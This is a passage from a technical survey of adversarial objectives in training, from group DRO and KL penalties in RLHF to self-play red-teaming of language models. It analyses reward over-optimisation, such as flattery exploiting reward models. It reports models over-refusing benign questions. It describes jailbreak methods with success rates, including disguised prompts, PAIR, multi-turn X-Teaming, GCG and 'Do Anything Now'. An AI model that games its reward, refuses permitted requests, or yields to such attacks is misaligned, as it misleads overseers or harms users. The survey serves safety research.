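where π may be a random mixture of policies. Copying the demonstrator earns exactly zero under any weights, so the value of the game is never negative. An equilibrium policy therefore matches the demonstrator whatever the true weights are. If the value is positive, it does better than the demonstrator by at least that amount.

Suppose the demonstrator scores 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on safety. One available policy scores 0.8 and 0.4, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. Each is worse than the demonstrator on one feature, so some weights make it score below the demonstrator overall. An even mixture of the two policies scores 0.6 on both features and beats the demonstrator by 0.1 under every weighting.

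The algorithm uses the same exponential weights as group DRO. In each round, ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for the current weights, and the adversary then shifts weight towards the features where that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. The output is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, and the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with k. The designer has to list the right features and know that more of each is better. If the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list, such as noise, the learner may do much worse on it than the demonstrator.

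### The adversary inside the KL penalty

Language model training often includes a reward adversary that nobody put there deliberately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then trains the language model to score well on it. The usual objective for a prompt is

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the language model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual reason for the penalty is that the reward model is more reliable on answers like those π₀ gives.

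The identity used earlier to find the worst case in a KL ball turns this objective into a game. Let Δ be any function that assigns a number to each response, and let π_Δ be the distribution proportional to π₀ exp(Δ/β). Then

β KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[Δ] − β log E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)] + β KL(π‖π_Δ)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when π_Δ equals π. The left side is therefore the maximum, over all Δ, of the first two terms on the right. This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Subtracting it from E_π[r] gives

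E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β log E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)] }

Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as playing against an adversary that subtracts Δ from the reward and adds the second term to the policy's payoff. That term grows more when the adversary lowers the reward of a response that π₀ gives often than when it lowers the reward of a rare response by the same amount. The adversary's best choice is Δ = β log(π/π₀), up to a constant. This lowers the reward of responses that training has made more likely and raises the reward of those it has made less likely.

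The table shows an example with two possible responses and β = 0.455.

| Response | Probability under π₀ | Score | Probability after training | Adversary's change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.27 | 0.27 |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.73 | 0.27 |

After the adversary's change, both responses have the same score, so the policy cannot gain by shifting probability between them. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best KL-penalised policy is indifferent in this way in general, including in multi-step tasks.

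*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) had proved a broader duality that covers any convex penalty on the policy. It also showed that the penalised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's worst-case reward. In the example, however, every policy is optimal for that reward, including one that always flatters, so the adversary's equilibrium choice does not identify the robust policy. The same was true of the even split between tasks in the first example of this reference.

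### Which reward errors the penalty covers

Suppose that the true reward is r − Δ, so Δ is the amount by which the reward model overrates each response. Brekelmans and colleagues derive the set of errors for which the penalised objective is a guarantee. If

E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

then the policy's true expected reward is at least E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀). In the example this is 0.50 − 0.23, or 0.27. A larger β permits larger errors, but it also lowers the reward that the policy can guarantee.

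The condition is restrictive. Because the exponential is convex, the reward model must not overrate π₀'s responses on average, so it has to underrate some responses enough to offset any it overrates. The condition fails if the flattering response should score 0 instead of 1 and the plain one is scored correctly. Subtracting β log E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)] from the bound gives a weaker guarantee that still holds. Here that term is also 0.27, so the guarantee falls to zero, which is exactly the reward the policy earns.

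The guarantee also depends on how the designer writes the penalty. Some methods add the policy's entropy to the objective, which rewards the policy for acting randomly. This produces the same policy as a KL penalty towards uniformly random actions, but the two objectives differ by a constant. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, because of this constant, the guarantee covers a different set of errors in each case.

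Heavy-tailed errors lie outside the set however strong the penalty is. The probability of extreme values of such an error falls more slowly than any exponential, so E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)] is infinite for every β, for the same reason that heavy-tailed losses made the worst case in a KL ball infinite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then earn arbitrarily high scores without being more useful than π₀, while staying arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence.

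Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates one of π₀'s responses by more than t is 1/t². A policy can then give responses overrated by more than 10,000 once in every thousand attempts with a KL divergence from π₀ of only about 0.01 nats. This adds at least 10 points of false reward on average. If the probability fell as e^(−t) instead, giving such responses equally often would require about 10 nats.

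Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit if the error and the true quality are both light-tailed, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models. One gave scores that looked roughly normal on 30,000 random token sequences. The other did so on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but its scores on random sequences were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text did not find an exploitable tail either. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

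These results make the heavy-tailed failure unlikely for those two models. They do not show that the good outcome will occur, because real errors probably depend on quality. For instance, a reward model that scores long answers too highly especially overrates long bad ones. Limiting rewards to a fixed range removes heavy tails, but a bounded reward model can still give flattery a high score, as the example shows.

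### Groups of people with different preferences

The penalty's adversary can change the score of any response, but it has no information about who disagrees with whom. Two methods from 2024 gave the adversary a list of groups instead. *MaxMin-RLHF*, by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts annotators into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then solves

max over π of { min over groups u of E_π[r_u] − β KL(π‖π₀) }

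*Group Robust Preference Optimization* trains directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It starts from known groups, such as people in different countries, and shifts weight towards groups with a high loss. Both methods apply group DRO to groups of people instead of types of text.

Max-min methods that use learned rewards have trouble comparing groups. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but it can stop that group from being the worst off. A max-min method therefore needs a common zero and scale for all groups, which the preference comparisons do not provide. Comparing groups by loss instead of reward avoids the arbitrary zero, but a group whose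 members answer inconsistently will have a high loss under any model.

### An adversary over stated preferences

A single response policy has to strike one compromise between groups. A policy that knows the user's preferences can do better. In Lee, Cho and Park (2026), *Which Preferences to Train On?*, the prompt starts with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The model trains on the correspondingly weighted sum of the scores from separate reward models. Their method, MAESTRO, lets an adversary choose which weights to practise:

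max over π of min over α of E[ Σ w_i J_i(π, w) ], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here J_i(π, w) is the expected score on objective i when the prompt includes the weights w. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of weights that add up to one. With two objectives, α = (5, 5) mostly produces balanced weights, α = (0.5, 0.5) mostly produces extreme ones, and α = (1, 1) makes all weights equally likely.

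Each training step updates the adversary and then the policy:

1. Draw eight sets of weights from the current Dirichlet distribution and generate a response for each.
2. Score each response on each objective by roughly the share of the other responses in the batch that it beats. This prevents a reward model with large numbers from dominating.
3. Estimate from these scores how the expected payoff changes with each α_i, and multiply α_i by exp(−η × that estimate), where η is a step size.
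4. Draw new weights from the updated distribution and train the policy on 64 responses with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

If the adversary could choose w freely, it could jump from one worst-case preference to another. Limits on α keep its choices spread over a range of similar preferences.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, and evaluated it at 11 weightings. The table shows each method's weighted score at the weighting where it performed worst, averaged over five runs.

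| Objectives | MAESTRO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Humorous and helpful | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Good and faithful summary (Reddit posts) | −0.28 | −0.18 |

In the harmless and helpful setting, training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with at least 18.53 for the alternatives and about 102 for training a separate model for each of the 11 weightings. A comparison with fixed Dirichlet distributions isolates the adversary's contribution. Of the three fixed distributions, (5, 5) was the best for harmless and helpful responses but the worst for humorous and helpful ones. The adversary matched or beat the best fixed distribution in both settings, although its advantage was modest in the harmless and helpful setting.

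The method helped less with summaries because the two objectives hardly conflicted. When the same responses serve nearly every preference, the adversary's choice of objective makes little difference. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness ranked 44% of response pairs in the same order, close to the 50% expected by chance. The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models agreed on only 26%, so a gain on one usually meant a loss on the other.

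Changing the weights on the reward models also can't correct the models themselves. In training on another dataset, HH-RLHF, policies asked to be mostly harmless refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another held out from training penalised them. All the methods compared had this problem. Reweighting does not help when the user has asked for the faulty score to dominate.

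MAESTRO's adversary scores higher when the policy's reward is lower, so it may favour weightings at which even the best possible policy would score poorly. Lee and colleagues prove that a policy that scores close to the best achievable at every weighting is also close to optimal in the game. But a policy can be optimal in the game and still score below the best achievable at many weightings.

### Robust regret for learned rewards

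Regret can remove this bias towards objectives with low achievable rewards if the benchmark is the best policy for the same reward function. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies this idea to errors in a single reward model. It addresses reward over-optimisation, in which the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising during training while its score on a better measure of quality rises and then falls.

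Their Wasserstein set of reward functions reduces to a simple limit. For each prompt, the adversary may change the scores of the possible responses by a total of at most δ. Let r_i be the reward model's score for response i and π_i the policy's probability of giving it. The policy's worst-case regret is then

max over i of { r_i + δ(1 − π_i) } − Σ π_j r_j

We can derive this by fixing the response i that would be best in hindsight. Raising its score by δ increases the regret by δ(1 − π_i), because the policy's expected score also rises by δπ_i. Lowering the score of another response j by δ increases the regret by δπ_j, which is never more than δ(1 − π_i). The adversary therefore spends its whole budget on one response that scores well and that the policy rarely gives.

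An adversary scored by low reward does the opposite and lowers the score of the policy's most likely response, which costs the policy δ times the largest π_i. Suppose there are three responses and δ = 2:

| Response | Score | Probability, low-reward adversary | Probability, regret adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The low-reward adversary makes the policy ignore the scores completely, and the policy's average score is 0.60. With the regret adversary, the average is 0.88. Wang and colleagues call the first result over-pessimism. They prove that if the true reward ranks the responses in the same order as the reward model, the policy trained against the regret adversary gets at least as much true reward as the one trained against the low-reward adversary.

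The theorem shows that robust regret sacrifices less when the reward model ranks responses correctly. But if the ranking were correct, a policy that always gave the top-scoring response would be better than either, and no adversary would be needed. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model ranks a bad response highest, and the theorem does not show how well robust regret protects the policy in that case.

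The evidence for this is experimental. The training method is GRPO with a bonus added to the scores of sampled responses, based on a smoothed version of the adversary's choice. The budget δ grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model because, again by the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the reward model's expected error is at most a multiple of this divergence plus a term that depends only on the initial model.

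Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and measured quality with a larger one. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. The table gives the highest quality score each method reached, measured as improvement over the initial model and averaged over five runs. It also gives the training score at the same point.

| Method | Peak quality score | Training score at the peak |
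|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, smoothed with growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Robust regret, unsmoothed | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Low-reward adversary | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The low-reward adversary did worse than training without an adversary, as the theory of over-pessimism would suggest. The best version of robust regret beat GRPO by 0.16, but the unsmoothed version did not, so the gain depends on the implementation as well as the objective. Quality could still decline if training continued past the peak, and a designer without the larger reward model would not know when to stop. The runs recorded the KL divergence but did not penalise it, so they do not show whether robust regret is better than the adversary that the ordinary KL penalty supplies.

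### Games between policies

Another line of work keeps the objective fixed and makes the opponent a second policy that answers the same prompts. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and Gokul Swamy and colleagues in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The payoff is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to the opponent's:

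max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The players have the same options, so the value of the game is 1/2. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

This approach can represent preferences that no reward function can. Suppose three equally large groups rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. The game still has an equilibrium, in which each player gives each answer a third of the time.

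The adversary in this game searches for a better answer, while the judge's standards stay the same. If 60% of people prefer answer X to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives X, however much the other 40% dislike it. MaxMin-RLHF would give weight to the 40%. The game also does not protect against a faulty judge, because both players are rewarded for winning the judge's approval.

### Proxy-boosting

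*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) replaces the single reward with a collection of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. A self-driving car might have to imitate human drivers reasonably well on ordinary roads and rarely collide in a set of hazardous situations. Once imitation meets its threshold, improving it further has no benefit, so it cannot make up for collisions. The hazardous situations have their own distribution, so it does not matter that they are rare on the road.

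The framework is called Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how well a model's results on samples carry over to new cases. The requirements themselves are samples from a larger population, and the aim is to make a violation unlikely for a requirement drawn at random from that population.

Their training algorithm, proxy-boosting, starts with equal weights on n requirements and repeats three steps for B rounds:

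1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average of the losses.
2. Test it on k fresh examples for each requirement, and subtract the threshold from the average loss to get the violation v_i, which is negative if the model passes.
3. Update the weights as in group DRO, with v_i in place of the group's loss and η as the step size.

The result is an ensemble that picks one of the B models at random each time it is used. The method is close to Syed and Schapire's algorithm, with thresholds in place of the demonstrator's scores.

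Theorem 5 of the paper bounds the ensemble's expected loss on every training requirement. It makes two assumptions. Some single model must satisfy all the requirements with a margin of at least γ, and every training run must come within ξ of the lowest possible weighted loss, where ξ is smaller than γ. Let ρ = γ − ξ. If losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the largest violation is at most

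−ρ + (log n)/(ηB) + η/2 + 2√( log((n + 1)/δ) / (2Bk) )

Here δ is the probability of failure, not the budget for changing rewards. The −ρ appears because each round's model beats the thresholds by at least ρ on weighted average. If the models kept violating one requirement, its weight would soon dominate the others, and the next model would have to satisfy it. The next two terms measure how slowly and how coarsely the weights adjust, and the last allows for errors in testing.

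With one fresh example per requirement in each round and η = ρ/2, it is enough to train

B ≥ 32 log((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

models. The ensemble then meets every threshold with ρ/4 to spare. For 1,000 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and a 5% probability of failure, this comes to 32 × 9.90 / 0.01, or about 31,700 models. The tests use another 31.7 million examples, not counting those used to train the models.

The number of models grows only with the logarithm of the number of requirements, so a million requirements would need about 53,800 models. The number of test examples grows much faster, to about 53.8 billion, because each round tests the new model on every requirement. Halving the margin ρ quadruples the number of models. More testing helps only up to a point, because even if the last term of the bound were zero, guaranteeing that 1,000 requirements just meet their thresholds would take about 1,400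 models. These numbers are sufficient under a worst-case bound, and far fewer models may work in practice, but the paper reports no experiments that would show how many.

The assumptions may be harder to satisfy than the budget. The theorem assumes that the model comes within ξ of the lowest possible loss in every round, and nobody can verify that a large neural network has done so. The guarantee also does not apply if two requirements conflict, because no single model can satisfy both.

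The guarantee also concerns the ensemble's average, so an expected collision rate of 0.5% could mean that one model in 200 always crashes. A user who draws that model gets no benefit from the other 199. The theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner must train on before it also meets new ones, so for now performance on unseen requirements has to be tested separately.

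### Whether the worst-off objective should govern

All the max-min methods in this section prioritize whichever objective or group is doing worst, however small that group is. As in the earlier examples, this can greatly reduce performance for the others.

Philosophers disagree about this rule, known as maximin. John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. John Harsanyi replied that people who did not know which position they would occupy should choose the highest average welfare, because maximin lets an extremely unlikely bad outcome outweigh everything else. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so his argument does not automatically apply to the tone of a chatbot's answers, where the worst-off user may be only mildly annoyed.

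The case for max-min is stronger when the objectives are uncertain estimates of the same goal and a mistake would be serious. If a designer cannot tell which of several reward models is right, a policy that is acceptable under all of them limits the damage. When the objectives reflect differences in users' tastes, it makes more sense to ask users what they want, as MAESTRO does. But that method also trains the model to disregard harmlessness when a user gives it no weight, and the adversary will choose this weighting more often if the model does badly on it. Thresholds are better for requirements like harmlessness, because user preferences then only affect the choice among responses that are safe enough.

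The designer's list of objectives also has political consequences. Adding a small group changes an average only slightly, but under max-min that group can determine the whole outcome if it is hard to satisfy. Its members might speak a language the model handles badly, or they might want help with fraud. The adversary selects objectives only by how poorly the policy scores on them, so the designer has to decide which groups' objectives belong on the list.

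## Training a language model against an attacker that writes its prompts

The adversaries described so far choose among options that a designer supplied, such as groups of data or reward functions. A language model's adversary can also be a second language model that writes the prompts. People who want a chatbot to break its rules rewrite their requests until one works, and an attacker model can do the same during training.

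### The game and the pull towards refusal

A round starts with a seed, a plainly worded request. The attacker rewrites it to get past the safety training of the defender, the model intended for use. The defender receives only the rewritten prompt and responds. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the response. Reinforcement learning then updates the defender to raise the score and the attacker to lower it.

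If the score measures only harm, the defender can win by refusing everything, because a judge will never label a refusal harmful. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested a Llama model trained with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. The model almost never gave harmful responses, but on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

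The usual remedy is to make half of the seeds benign and add a second reward for refusing only when a refusal is right. The table uses the values from *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which are 1 point for harmlessness and 0.5 for correctly deciding whether to refuse.

| Prompt | Response | Harm score | Refusal score | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
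| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign | Helpful answer | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the defender cannot tell whether a prompt is harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is h. Refusing earns 0.5 + h on average. Complying earns 1.5 − 3h, if complying with a harmful prompt produces a harmful answer. Complying is therefore better only when h is below 1/4. For a harm reward r_h and a refusal reward r_f, the threshold is

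r_f / (r_h + 2r_f)

With no refusal reward, the threshold is zero, so refusing is never worse than answering. The threshold stays below one half no matter how large the refusal reward is. So the designer sets how cautious the model is through the ratio of two rewards, perhaps without realising it.

The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker also gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. It therefore learns to disguise harmful prompts and to make harmless ones look suspicious.

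### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a method by Liu and colleagues, a single language model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. In both roles, it reasons privately before writing the text its opponent sees. A judge called WildGuard then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. These labels determine the harm and refusal rewards.

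Both roles also receive a small reward for separating their private reasoning from their answer, and the attacker receives an additional reward if its prompt keeps the seed's intent. Without this second reward, the attacker could turn a benign seed into a harmful request and upset the balance of the training data. The attacker rewrites only half of the 26,000 seeds, and the defender sees the rest unchanged.

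Sharing one set of parameters causes a problem because each round rewards one role and penalises the other. If the defender wins nine rounds in ten, comparing all responses with a common average would discourage nearly every attack, including the better ones, and encourage nearly every defence. Self-RedTeam therefore subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation separately for each role, so that attacks are compared only with other attacks. Liu and colleagues found this step critical.

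The game's rewards do not measure the quality of an answer, so on a benign prompt a dull answer earns as much as an excellent one, provided that it is harmless and not a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore add ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 examples that the model produced before the game began, which pulls it back towards its earlier conversational style.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, in percentages. The attacks are the disguised harmful requests in the WildGuardTest benchmark. The benign prompts are harmless requests written to look like attacks. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the answers with a GPT-4 model's.

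| Training | Attacks that succeed | Benign prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 16.9 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, added fine-tuning | 12.2 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, added fine-tuning | 8.0 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play reduced successful attacks by about a third compared with training on fixed attacks when both included the added fine-tuning, and by slightly more when neither did. The fine-tuning restored conversational quality but made the model somewhat less safe. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, however, which tell the model to play a character without rules, the two fine-tuned versions were almost equal, at 10.6% for self-play and 10.4% for fixed attacks.

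The private reasoning had mixed effects. On the same Qwen model, self-play without the reasoning or the added fine-tuning looks better on two measures, allowing only 4.7% of attacks and keeping an AlpacaEval win rate of 37.7%. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the version without reasoning answered 52.8% of the disguised benign prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

Liu and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to the model under test. PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly revises a prompt after reading the response, succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns that each look acceptable alone, still succeeded on 66% of requests, down from 76%, a difference of five requests out of 50. Self-RedTeam's game ends after a single prompt and response, so the defender never trained against multi-turn attacks.

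### What the equilibrium theorem requires

Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem: if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. In the theorem's version of the game, an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some prompt x. An attacker that always sends x would then hold the defender's payoff to −1.
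2. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as that, so the equilibrium payoff must also be −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would get 0 against this attacker. The defender would gain by switching, so the players were not at an equilibrium.

The argument assumes a fixed response to each prompt. If the defender randomises, as language models usually do, the argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. Wen and colleagues point out that some responses can then still be unsafe. For example, the attacker might always send a request that is best refused, which the defender refuses. On another prompt, the defender gives a perfect answer half the time and an unsafe one otherwise. The average score there is zero, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, and because the prompt is never sent, the unsafe answers don't lower the defender's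 score. The pair is therefore an equilibrium despite the unsafe responses. A defender that refuses every prompt is also at equilibrium with this attacker, so the theorem doesn't guarantee helpfulness either.

The theorem also assumes an exact equilibrium. If the attacker could still gain ε by changing its strategy and the defender could gain δ, the same steps give an average score of at least −(ε + δ) on every prompt. This bound is strong when both numbers are small, but ε is the gain from the most damaging attack that exists, so showing that it is small requires searching for that attack. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one.

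In step 1, the attacker must be able to send any prompt. But the trained attacker rewrites seed prompts from a fixed collection, and it is rewarded for keeping their intent and penalized for drifting from its original writing style. Liu and colleagues treat the format and intent rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits. An outsider can ignore the limits, for example by sending meaningless strings of characters or building up a request over ten messages.

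In the theorem, a response is "safe" if the judge scores it zero or higher. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, an equilibrium defender may give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains don't come from such errors, since the defenders also improved under judges not used in training and on benchmarks with predefined labels.

The last premise is that refusals score zero. The training rewards do not follow it exactly, since refusing a harmful prompt earns more than refusing a benign one. The proof still works if every refusal scores at least zero and every unsafe response scores below zero, which is true when the harm reward exceeds the refusal reward. Penalising unnecessary refusals enough to push their score below zero would remove the guarantee, because refusing would no longer be a safe option on every prompt.

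### MAGIC: separate models and alternating turns

Wen and colleagues argue that one set of parameters cannot be trained well for two opposed aims, so they train the attacker and defender as separate models. They also change the equilibrium concept to subgame perfection, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every response the defender might give to a prompt then has the highest score available for that prompt, so it scores at least as high as a refusal.

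This closes the gap left by randomisation, but almost entirely because of the condition that the defender responds as well as possible to every prompt. A model that meets this condition is safe whether or not an attacker exists. In the early example with policies A and B, the policy had to compromise between the tasks because it could not tell them apart. A defender reads the prompt before it responds, so in principle it does not have to compromise. It still needs an attacker during training, because training covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and the attacker chooses which ones.

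An ordinary safety-trained model makes a poor attacker because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. Wen and colleagues therefore start by fine-tuning the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker and the model it targets then take turns training, switching every 15 steps, and each is frozen while the other learns.

With Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on WildGuardTest was 22.8% for the original model, 6.5% for Self-RedTeam and 0.9% for MAGIC. But MAGIC also reduced the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered from 93.6% to 88.8%, and its AlpacaEval win rate from 38.1% to 31.0%. Self-RedTeam raised the win rate to 42.5%. The declines under MAGIC were much smaller with the 7-billion-parameter model.

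The judge in this test, Qwen3Guard, was also the judge in MAGIC's training, whereas Self-RedTeam was trained with WildGuard. A test with GPT-4o as judge gives a fairer comparison. In that test, PAIR succeeded 44% of the time against the original 7-billion-parameter model, 32% against Self-RedTeam and 25% against MAGIC, so MAGIC's lead was much smaller than with Qwen3Guard as judge. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded on most requests against all three models, with rates of 94.9% against the original model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC.

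In one experiment, training the attacker along with the defender made the defender more useful but no harder to attack than training it against a frozen attacker. The defender trained with the full method allowed 19.8% of attacks that used disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, compared with 12.7% for the defender trained against a frozen attacker. But it answered 94.5% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 81.2%, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 33.2%, compared with 23.5%.

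### AdvGame and the case against a zero-sum reward

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) question whether the game should be zero-sum. They want the defender to answer benign requests and to deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither answers nor deflects. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, so it never learns to disguise harmful requests and the defender never learns to recognise disguised ones.

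The AdvGame method rewards the attacker for getting the response that would suit the other kind of seed. The simplified scores below show the difference.

| Seed | Response | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Compliance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Benign | Compliance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Deflection | 0 | 1 | 1 |
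| Benign | Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In AdvGame, the two players' scores add up to 1 except when the defender writes gibberish, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game apart from that case. Even so, the general argument that an equilibrium policy has the best worst case no longer applies, because the attacker isn't rewarded for everything that hurts the defender. It gains nothing from prompts that make the defender write gibberish, although a model that does so is useless to its users.

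The objection also applies less directly to Self-RedTeam than to a negated version of AdvGame's judge. If WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the defender earns the full reward for gibberish on benign prompts, and the attacker gains nothing. The reward then gives the defender no incentive to write coherently, so that incentive has to come from the added fine-tuning and the KL penalty.

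AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways too. Its attacker and defender are separate models, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe to release. Its judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. The models that generate text during training are slow-moving averages of the models being updated, which smooths out sudden changes.

Three research groups tested the same Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B with different judges. The judges in the table are WildGuard (Liu and colleagues), Qwen3Guard (Wen and colleagues) and GPT-4o (Paulus and colleagues). The attacks come from WildGuardTest, and the disguised benign prompts come from WildJailbreak.

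| Judge of attack success | Model | Attacks that succeed (%) | Benign prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Original | 30.3 | 99.2 |
| WildGuard | Self-RedTeam | 17.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | Original | 36.5 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | Self-RedTeam | 25.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | MAGIC | 2.3 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 38.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | Self-RedTeam | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | AdvGame | 1.2 | 94.4 |

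Both newer methods stop far more of these attacks than Self-RedTeam but answer slightly fewer benign prompts. AdvGame also did better against PAIR, which succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. It had no advantage against GCG, an automated search that usually produces unreadable text. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately limited their attacker to readable language.

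The results on Llama-3.1-8B are less one-sided. AdvGame allowed 42.0% of "Do Anything Now" attacks, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam, and it refused or failed to answer about 30% of the disguised benign prompts. The Self-RedTeam figures for Llama come from a model that Paulus and colleagues trained with the public code. That model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 29.9% to 13.1%, while Liu and colleagues reported a much smaller drop for their own model, from 24.7% to 21.4%.

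It is hard to tell how much of AdvGame's advantage comes from giving up the zero-sum form. The nearest comparison is a version of AdvGame that keeps the swapped rewards and separate models but uses numerical scores and GRPO, the algorithm introduced earlier for reasoning problems. This version lost much of the advantage. On WildJailbreak, it allowed 22.3% of attacks, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for the main version of AdvGame. On HarmBench, the figures were 14.9%, 16.8% and 4.7%. The main version's WildJailbreak figure rose to 49.5% without the averaged models, to 30.8% when responses were scored one at a time, and to only 16.6% when the attacker was frozen. The quality of the judge's signal and the stability of training thus mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning.

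The amount of compute also differed. Self-RedTeam took two to four hours on four GPUs, or at most 16 GPU-hours. AdvGame's runs could take 48 hours on 16 GPUs of the same type, or 768 GPU-hours.

### Attackers that keep using the same trick

An attacker gets the same reward for repeating a successful tactic as for finding a new one. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, because the defender learned to resist whichever ones the attacker overused.

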